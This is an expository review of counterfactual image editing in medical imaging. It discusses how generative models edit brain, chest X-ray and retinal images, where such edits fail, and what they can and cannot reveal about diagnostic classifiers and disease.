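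They also tested the models on scans of people aged 12 to 28 from a different study. The plain autoencoder had been the most effective model on familiar data, but it was the least reliable at changing the ventricles in these scans. Its error for the ventricles rose from 0.028 to 0.488, while the hierarchical autoencoder's stayed at 0.082.

Newer chest X-ray models still have trouble changing one attribute without altering others. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) changed the direction from which an X-ray appears to have been taken and used classifiers to check the results. Their flow-based model, RadCF, produced the requested view in 99.6 per cent of cases, and the patient's apparent sex stayed the same in 94.8 per cent. But the classifier's prediction for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) matched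 the original in only 72.6 per cent, and the best of three other models reached 76.2 per cent. Classifiers also make mistakes on real X-rays, so classifier error may explain some of these mismatches.

Scoring a model with a classifier can also reward the confounding that the test should detect. Suppose most patients with the disease in the training archive are old, and the classifier has learned to rely partly on signs of age. A model that makes patients look older would then get a better effectiveness score for adding the disease.

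### Edits that change the eye

An edited scan can be realistic and effective but still show a different person. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, using 43,165 scans of 6,157 eyes from patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages the centre of the retina. The scans show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Chest X-rays contain obvious clues to identity, such as the shape of the ribs and heart, but the clues in retinal scans are subtle features, such as the thickness of the layers, which the disease also changes.

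The researchers adapted one medical image generator to three of the editing methods described earlier: SDEdit, which adds noise and then removes it; Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses attention maps; and InstructPix2Pix, which learns from pairs of images. The pairs were real scans of the same eye taken at different times. For each method, they chose one setting based only on realism and successful editing, and another that also took identity into account.

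Four clinically trained readers then each judged whether 240 pairs of scans showed the same eye. There were 60 pairs for each method and 60 of unedited scans, and half the pairs in each set came from different eyes. The readers agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.67, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 perfect agreement). When SDEdit ran at the setting chosen without regard to identity, they judged more often than not that an edited scan showed a different eye from its original. They judged pairs from Prompt-to-Prompt and InstructPix2Pix about as accurately as pairs of unedited scans. A network trained to compare eyes, with an F1 score of 0.97, also measured the greatest loss of identity for SDEdit at this setting.

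Weaker edits preserved the eye better and seemed to match the requested disease stage almost as well. However, the classifier that judged the stage had an F1 score of only 0.57, and only 26 per cent of the test cases involved a change of stage. In those cases, stronger edits brought the stage closer to the requested one, so the disadvantage of weaker edits is probably larger when the disease has to change.

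Posada and colleagues also compared each edit with the change that had actually occurred in the patient's eye. If e_s, e_t and e_g are an encoder's vectors for the original scan, the real later scan and the edited scan, the score is

cos(e_t − e_s, e_g − e_s)

A score of 1 means the edit moves the vector in the same direction as the real change. The cosine ignores the size of the change, so an edit half as strong could score just as well. The real change also includes ageing and differences in how the patient sat at the scanner. This score, like the paired training of InstructPix2Pix, is therefore better suited to predicting how an eye will develop than to showing how it would look today without the disease.

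### Attribute amplification

Edits can also exaggerate attributes that nobody asked to change. *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024) found this in a hierarchical autoencoder for chest X-rays. After ordinary training, the model often failed to make the requested change, particularly adding or removing a pleural effusion. A common remedy is to continue training with fixed classifiers that check the edited image for the requested attributes. But these classifiers also check the other attributes, and training favors images that they classify with high confidence, so the model can exaggerate those attributes too.

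Suppose the classifier gives a patient's mild effusion a probability of 0.65, and the user asks the model to change only the patient's sex. The loss for the effusion is −log 0.65, or 0.43. If the model makes the effusion more obvious and the probability rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. The model therefore learns to make mild disease look severe and healthy people look healthier.

The researchers solve this by using the classifier's output for the original X-ray as the target for every attribute that should stay the same. If that output is 0.65, the loss is lowest when the edited image also gets 0.65. The table shows the AUC, in per cent, of classifiers for three attributes after a change of sex. Values above those for real X-rays indicate amplification.

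| Images | Race | Sex | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 93.8 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Sex changed, no further training | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Sex changed, certainty rewarded | 97.1 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Sex changed, original answers as targets | 93.3 | 99.7 | 94.5 |

The third row scores very well on the usual measure of effectiveness because the classifier recognises the new sex almost perfectly. Xia and colleagues then reversed the test by training new classifiers on the edited images and applying them to real X-rays. For sex, the AUC was only 79.6 per cent with images from the third row, compared with 90.0 for the fourth row and 99.6 for real training images. The third row's images had evidently become too extreme for a classifier to learn from them what real patients look like. The improved version in the fourth row still differed noticeably from real data.

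Diffusion models can amplify attributes for another reason. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, traced the problem to guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model follow its instructions more closely. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the attributes c and once without them, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

n_guided = n(∅) + ω (n(c) − n(∅))

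With ω = 1, this is the ordinary prediction. Larger values strengthen the requested change, but they also strengthen the other attributes, because c contains all of them. In one mammogram, a request to change breast density also produced more of the circular skin markers that appear in some images.

The researchers split the attributes into those that the request affects and those that should stay the same, and gave each group its own weight:

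n_guided = n(∅) + ω₁ (n(c₁) − n(∅)) + ω₂ (n(c₂) − n(∅))

If the attributes in the first group shift a predicted value by 2 and those in the second shift it by 1, ordinary guidance with ω = 3 turns these shifts into 6 and 3. With ω₁ = 3 and ω₂ = 1, they become 6 and 1. When sex was changed in chest X-rays, the AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same rose by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance and by 0.6 points with separate weights. The method requires no new training, but users must know which attributes belong in which group and find suitable weights by trial and error. The formula also assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image.

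Attributes such as sex affect much of an X-ray, but some edits should change only one structure, such as the left lung. Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, found that checking the structure's area with a network that outputs one number could lead to unwanted changes across the whole image. Using a network that outlines the structure instead made the edits more local.

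### What a causal graph adds

Several of these models build on a structural causal model, which lists the assumed direct causes of every variable and gives a function for each:

variable = f(direct causes, u)

Here u stands for everything else that affects the variable. To generate a counterfactual, the computer works out u from the observed case, changes the attribute and recalculates everything that depends on it. For the 75-year-old patient, the formula at the start of this section gives u = 52 − 35 − 10 = 7. Setting d to 0 and keeping her age and u the same gives 35 + 0 + 7 = 42 ml, the correct answer. In RadCF, u is the noise from which the flow would generate the patient's X-ray. The computer runs the flow backwards to find this noise, then forwards with the new attribute.

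The answer depends on the graph. If a researcher left out age, a model fitted to the two archives would attribute the whole difference of 20 ml to the disease. The patient's u would be 52 − 45 = 7, and her volume without the disease would be 25 + 7 = 32 ml, the same as the unpaired map gives. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. These models also generally assume that no variable affects itself through a loop and that the u's of different variables are independent, which rules out any unrecorded cause that affects both the disease and the image.

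Researchers often simplify the graph further. The chest X-ray study of attribute amplification assumed that sex, race and disease were independent, so it counted any effect of one on another as an error. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph in which nothing causes age, sex or diagnosis. So if we ask how a healthy person's brain would look 20 years later, its model changes the brain but not the diagnosis, although age raises the risk of many diseases.

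Li and colleagues build some anatomical knowledge into the images. Their graph predicts how a change in diagnosis alters the volume of each brain region, and a second step redraws the region's outline to match. To enlarge a region of the cortex by 50 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), the program adds the 50 voxels of neighbouring fluid that most resemble cortex. It never moves the border with the white matter underneath. A diffusion model then generates the scan from the new outlines.

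Scans made this way reproduced subtle differences in the cortex that an earlier study had found between people with and without alcohol use disorder, but the competing models' scans did not. The earlier study used the same participants and reported a difference between groups, so the result shows that the scans can capture small changes in volume, but not that alcohol caused them.

Such models also need large collections of scans with recorded attributes, which few hospitals have. Xing and colleagues therefore started with a generator trained on one collection of chest X-rays and adapted it to others by adding small corrections to its existing weights. In one example, they changed a patient's apparent sex after using only 10 per cent of the new collection's training data. RadCF works on a compressed version of the X-ray, so the counterfactual also lacks any detail that the encoder discards.

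Even with the correct graph and unlimited data, the counterfactual for one patient may remain open. If u is symmetric around zero, the formula

v = (age − 40) + 10d + (1 − 2d)u

produces exactly the same volumes across sick and healthy people as the original one. It differs only in reversing the sign of u for people with the disease, much like the mirrored lesion sizes in unpaired translation. For our patient, it gives u = −7 and a volume of 28 ml without the disease instead of 42. To exclude it, we can assume that u always pushes the volume in the same direction, whether or not a person is ill. A scan from before the disease could test this assumption. The original formula implies that her ventricles measured 37 ml five years ago, and the alternative implies 23 ml.

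## Can image translation reveal what a diagnostic model sees?

Nobody can scan a patient's brain as it would be without her disease, but claims about a diagnostic network are easier to check because its input can be edited. If a doctor suspects that a network flags scans because of large ventricles, she can edit a scan to show smaller ones, run the network again and see whether the diagnosis changes. Saliency maps, the usual tool, show where the important pixels are but not what is important about them. Several research groups have used image translation to find edits that change the diagnosis without guessing them first.

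### Where the important pixels are

A saliency map displays the result of an attribution method as a heat map. The simplest version gives each pixel xᵢ the value |∂s/∂xᵢ|, where s is the classifier's score for a diagnosis such as pneumonia. These maps tend to be speckled. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the grids of activations in a late convolutional layer instead:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Here Aₖ is the grid that filter k produces, and αₖ is the derivative of s with respect to that grid, averaged over its positions. If stronger activations of a filter raise the score, the map is brighter wherever that filter is active. The map is smoother but coarse. With an 8 × 8 grid, each cell covers a 32 × 32 block of a 256 × 256 scan.

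A saliency map can look sensible without reflecting what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests to detect this. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. The other retrains the network on shuffled labels. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both cases. Plain derivatives and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sharpens its maps by discarding negative signals on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when the later layers were random. It behaved much like an edge detector, which picks out edges in the image regardless of the diagnosis.

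Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of these results may come from the test images rather than the methods. For example, if a picture shows one object on an empty background, almost any map will highlight the object. But saliency methods have also done poorly on medical images. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on chest X-rays. They checked whether the maps marked the abnormality, changed when the weights were random, and agreed between separately trained networks. Every method failed at least one of these checks.

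Even a map that passes every check doesn't show what the network responds to. Pneumonia makes parts of the lung look cloudy on an X-ray. A classifier that measures cloudiness depends on those parts whether they are cloudy or clear, so the map may highlight them in both cases. Properties such as heart size don't have a single location.

### A brighter fovea

Diabetic macular edema is a swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina, and a leading cause of preventable blindness. Doctors diagnose it from a three-dimensional scan called optical coherence tomography (OCT), but screening programmes mostly use flat colour photographs. Since a photograph doesn't show the retina's thickness directly, graders look for hard exudates, yellow deposits of fat that often accompany the swelling.

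Earlier researchers had trained two networks of the same design on the same photographs. One learned from graders' judgments of the photographs and had an AUC of 0.74 (the chance that it scored a random patient with edema above a random one without). The other learned from graders' judgments of the patients' OCT scans and had an AUC of 0.85. The second network must have found something in the photographs that the photograph graders didn't use, and Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) tried to identify it in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*.

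They first retrained the network on circular cut-outs of different sizes, centred on either the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, or the fovea, the small pit in the middle of the macula. Most of the information came from around the fovea. Grad-CAM highlighted the same area for the better network but the exudates for the weaker one. Neither result explained what was different about a fovea in a swollen retina.

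The researchers then trained a CycleGAN to translate between photographs of eyes with and without edema. They gave it a direct path from each input pixel to the output and had it learn a correction to the input rather than a whole new image, so it could easily copy whatever didn't differ between the two groups. Some of its changes were too faint to notice after one translation, so they applied the same generator up to four times in a row. When they translated images towards edema, hard exudates appeared and the fovea became brighter with each pass. When they translated in the other direction, the exudates faded and the fovea darkened.

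To test whether these changes mattered to a classifier, the researchers used one that had played no part in training the CycleGAN. If the generators swapped the two classes perfectly, every comparison the classifier had got right would now be wrong, and its AUC would fall from 0.85 to 0.15. On 200 photographs, the AUC fell with repeated translation. Using a separate classifier is important because a CycleGAN can hide signals in its images. A generator trained to change this classifier's output might learn to do so with an invisible pattern, but training without the classifier's feedback does not favor such patterns.

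This check is limited because both networks learned from the same photographs and so could share a confounder. A change in the score also doesn't show which feature the classifier responded to, because the translation changed the exudates, the fovea and perhaps other features together.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues therefore reduced each photograph to 30 numbers, the average red, green and blue within ten circles of increasing size around the fovea. They trained two simple classifiers on these numbers, with and without a label for whether exudates were present. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

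| Input | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour averages | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| Presence of exudates | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Both | 81.4 | 82.2 |

The full network scored 84.7 on the same measure. Exudates alone scored about as well as the network trained on graders' judgments of photographs. Adding the colour averages, which are crude measurements, closed seven or eight of the 10.6 points between exudates alone and the full network. This shows that colour around the fovea contains information about edema that graders weren't using.

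The simple classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the same information. Two classifiers that are each right about 85 of 100 patients can disagree about as many as 30 of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. The averages may also reflect other features. Exudates, for instance, are also bright, so any inside a circle raise its average. We could learn more by comparing the simple classifier's answers with the network's, patient by patient, including the mistakes. Better still, we could brighten only the fovea in real photographs and see whether the network's score rises more than when we brighten another area equally.

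### Adding the classifier to the loss

A translator trained on two archives learns what separates the archives, and a classifier may use only part of that. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, measured how much this matters for a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with 91.7 per cent accuracy. An ordinary CycleGAN trained on the same images changed the network's diagnosis in only 38 per cent of the test images. The researchers then added a term to CycleGAN's loss that depends on the classifier C:

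L_counter = E‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖² + E‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖²

C outputs the probabilities that an image is healthy and that it shows pneumonia. G translates healthy images, and F translates images with pneumonia. The targets for a translated healthy image are 0 for healthy and 1 for pneumonia, so if C still gives it 0.7 and 0.3, the first term is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. With this addition, the diagnosis changed in 95 per cent of images.

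The addition also removes the independence that made the retinal check informative. A generator trained against a classifier can lower the loss with any pattern the classifier responds to, visible or not. The 95 per cent result shows that the edits work on this classifier, but not that they work because of the cloudiness a person notices. Testing the edits on a second, independently trained classifier could help, although it might use different features from the first.

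All of these CycleGANs change everything at once. StylEx, which *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced, separates the changes. It builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator with thousands of internal settings called style coordinates. One coordinate often controls one visible property, such as whether an animal's mouth is open. An encoder E lets StylEx reproduce a given image x as x′ = G(E(x), C(x)), and the loss is

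L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

The first three terms make the image realistic, regularize the generator and keep the copy x′ close to the original x. The last term measures how much the classifier's output for the copy differs from its output for the original. If the classifier gives the original a probability of 0.9 and the copy 0.6, this term is 0.31. Without it, a generator trained on retinal photographs could leave out the tiny lesions that the diagnosis depends on.

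After training, the computer raises and lowers each coordinate in many images and records the average effect on the classifier. It picks the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the images whose classification that coordinate changed strongly, and repeats the search on the rest. For a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs, the search found properties such as eye shape and whether the ears were pointed or floppy. *Explaining in Style* stresses that the goal is to explain what the classifier has learned, including its biases, rather than the true difference between the classes.

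### Changing only the shape of the brain

Liu, Adeli and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond Saliency Maps*, trained two simulators for brain scans, one that adds a disease and one that removes it. Instead of asking for the opposite diagnosis, they asked for a fixed shift in the classifier's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. For a patient's scan Y and its healthier version Ŷ, the loss is

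max(P(Ŷ) − P(Y), −δ)

where P is the logit and δ is the required shift. Take a mild case with a logit of 3 and a severe one with a logit of 15. With δ = 12.5, the simulator has to bring them down to at least −9.5 and 2.5, so the severe case can remain the more severe of the two. A loss that asked only for the opposite diagnosis pushed all patients towards nearly the same score in the researchers' tests, and the information about severity disappeared.

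The simulators can be made to output a warping field, which moves tissue around without generating new image content. For a classifier that detected Alzheimer's disease with 88 per cent accuracy, simulating the disease enlarged the ventricles and shrank the surrounding tissue, as doctors would expect. But a warp can only show changes of shape, so these images wouldn't reveal whether the classifier also relied on the brightness or texture that a particular scanner produces.

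Liu and colleagues also tested their method on artificial images, where they knew the true difference between the two groups. Each image contained four blurry spots, two of which tended to be brighter in the second group. Without the warping step, the simulator changed only those two spots, and its result matched the true difference better than four saliency methods did.

However, the classifier does not necessarily use the true difference between the groups. The brightness ranged from 1 to 5 in the first group and from 4 to 8 in the second. If both spots in an image had the same brightness, as the description suggests, a classifier could use just one of them and be right 87.5 per cent of the time, the best possible result. The classifier in the experiment scored exactly 87.5 per cent, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it used one spot or both.

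Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2021), in *ICAM-reg*, argue against explaining existing classifiers, because a classifier needs only the most reliable signs of a disease and can ignore the rest, while a doctor may want to see all of them. Their system produces the prediction and the images together. One encoder stores what is irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the general shape of the brain, and an added discriminator penalises it if its code reveals the diagnosis. A second encoder stores what is relevant, and a layer on top of its code predicts the diagnosis or a number such as the patient's age.

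ICAM-reg translates a scan by keeping the first code and drawing random versions of the second until its own classifier assigns one to the other class. Repeating the draw gives an average difference map and shows how much the maps vary. Bass and colleagues used such maps to examine people whose predicted brain age was far from their real age. Because the predictor is part of the system, the maps are little help in understanding a separate classifier a hospital may already use. They can also include confounders, because the second code holds anything that helps separate the groups.

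### Steering a diffusion model

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, combined a classifier with a diffusion model to edit retinal images in both directions, from healthy to diseased and back. As in SDEdit, they add noise to a photograph, here up to the halfway point, and then remove it. At each denoising step, the classifier and the original photograph both influence the result. In simplified form, the formula from an earlier version of the work, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), is

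shift = s (λ_c u − λ_d v)

where u is the direction of change that most quickly raises the probability of the requested diagnosis, v is the one that most quickly increases the distance from the original, and both have length 1. The factor s sets the size of the step.

An ordinary classifier's direction u often led to images that barely differed from the original, because tiny changes were enough to alter the classifier's output. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier to keep the same answer under small disturbances, which made it depend on larger and more visible features. This robust classifier gave clear lesions but was less accurate (74 per cent against 81 per cent, averaged over the two classes). As a compromise, they used the robust classifier's direction but kept it within 30 degrees of the ordinary one's.

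The compromise makes the pictures better but harder to interpret. A lesion may appear in the result because of the robust classifier or the diffusion model, even if the ordinary classifier would have changed its diagnosis without it. To find out which added lesions are necessary to change the ordinary classifier's diagnosis, we would have to remove them one at a time and run the classifier again after each removal.

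The weight λ_d also affects what the user sees. At 0.5, the setting the researchers chose, 14 per cent of the diseased photographs kept their diagnosis after an edit meant to make them look healthy. Lowering the weight to 0.3 reduced this to 6 per cent. At 0.2, the edit removed the lesions but also erased the original pattern of blood vessels in many places. A version with five grades of disease could not produce convincing images of the two most severe grades, probably because the training data contained few examples of them.

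### What people learn from the images

Ilanchezian and colleagues tested whether edited photographs looked real by showing six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers three photographs at a time, two real and one edited. The participants picked out the edited one in 36.3 per cent of trials (95 per cent confidence interval 31.7 to 41.1), hardly better than the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. The ophthalmologists found the edited photograph 90.4 per cent of the time when it was made with an older method that uses no diffusion model.

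Edited OCT scans were easier to recognise. When the edit was supposed to make a diseased scan healthy, the ophthalmologists identified it in about two thirds of trials. The diffusion model often filled in the cavities left by the disease but didn't restore the retina's normal thickness. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have relied on texture and ignored thickness, in which case the flaw would reveal something about the classifier. The flaw could equally be a weakness of the diffusion model.

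In a second study, five ophthalmologists judged whether photographs showed disease that needed a referral. They judged 81 per cent of the real photographs and 78 per cent of the edited ones correctly. The selection favoured the edited images, because the researchers included only those that more than five participants had mistaken for real in the first study. The sample of 20 images of each kind was also too small to rule out a considerable difference. The odds of a correct answer for edited images were 0.83 times those for real ones, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.65.

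These studies test whether doctors find the images believable, not whether the images help anyone understand a classifier. Mertes and colleagues tested understanding with 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw 12 chest X-rays with one kind of explanation and predicted the classifier's diagnosis for each. Half of the classifier's diagnoses were wrong, so participants couldn't do well just by diagnosing the X-rays correctly. One group received translated X-rays, and the other two received heat maps from the saliency methods LIME and LRP.

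The group with translated images predicted the diagnosis much better than the groups with either kind of heat map, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They were also more satisfied with the explanations, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. They trusted the system more than the LRP group did. But they did not trust it significantly more than the LIME group, whose predictions were much worse, so trust was evidently a poor guide to how well people understood the classifier.

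The prediction task favoured translated images, though. Translation nearly always moved an image towards the opposite diagnosis, so if the lungs became cloudier, the participant could infer that the original diagnosis was "healthy" without understanding anything else. The participants' written descriptions are better evidence. Those who had seen translated images mentioned cloudiness or clarity more often, while some in the other groups thought that the classifier relied on the abdomen or the spine. But the researchers counted cloudiness as the right answer because it defined the training labels, and they had not shown separately that the classifier used it.

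### Three claims and the test for each

A convincing edit may seem to support any of three claims:

1. The classifier responds to this change.
2. The change marks the disease in the data.
3. The change is part of the disease.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight classifiers for photographs of the retina and outer eye and for chest X-rays. They then asked a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists to interpret the image changes that affected the predictions. Some matched textbook signs, such as an enlarged heart on abnormal X-rays and narrowed arteries in the retinas of people with high blood pressure. Others were less expected. Thicker eyeliner, for example, raised the probability of low haemoglobin that a classifier predicted from a photograph of the eye.

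Testing the first claim requires an intervention on the classifier. StylEx does much of this by changing one coordinate and recording the new output. But the coordinate may also alter something the panel didn't notice, and the search selected that coordinate because it affects the classifier. A cleaner test would be to photograph the same people with and without eyeliner, run the classifier on both pictures, and compare the effect with that of some other make-up. For changes that people can't make in real life, researchers can edit real images by hand and use an equally large but irrelevant edit as a control.

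The second claim is about patients, so we can test it without the classifier. We would measure the property in real images not used in training, and compare people with and without the disease, matched for age, sex and scanner. Suppose 12 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men have low haemoglobin, and 60 per cent of women and no men wear eyeliner. If there are as many women as men, 12 per cent of people with eyeliner have low haemoglobin, compared with about 5 per cent of those without. Among women alone, the difference disappears. Lang and colleagues found that the same change also raised the classifier's predicted probability that the person was female, which fits the explanation that sex accounts for the link.

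The answer can also depend on how the data were collected. A pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, but a thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel suspected that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were unusually healthy. In another hospital, the association might be reversed. Similarly, the brightness of an X-ray affected whether a classifier labelled it abnormal, perhaps because staff use portable machines for patients too ill to stand. The paper is inconsistent about the direction, linking abnormality to overexposure in one place and underexposure in others.

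These explanations are guesses made after seeing the results, and a panel can often find one for either direction. A higher collarbone on the X-ray lowered one classifier's predicted probability that the patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because collarbones appear higher in images taken at the bedside and Black patients in the United States are in hospital more often. It then pointed out that white patients made up a larger share of the bedside images in this collection. Checking the collarbone's position separately in bedside and standard images would test that explanation.

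The third claim requires evidence about causes, which edited images cannot provide. Lang and colleagues say their method was not designed to establish causes, partly because the images don't show whether the sign or the disease came first. One of their more promising findings is that paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of high blood sugar. The panel suggested that diabetes may damage the oil glands there. To test this, doctors could examine the glands directly and follow people from before they develop diabetes.

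Doctors could also use treatment to test whether the swelling in macular edema makes the fovea brighter. They could photograph eyes before and after a treatment that reduces the swelling, with the same camera and lighting, and photograph untreated eyes on the same days. If the fovea darkens only in eyes where the swelling has gone down, the brightness very likely comes from the swelling.
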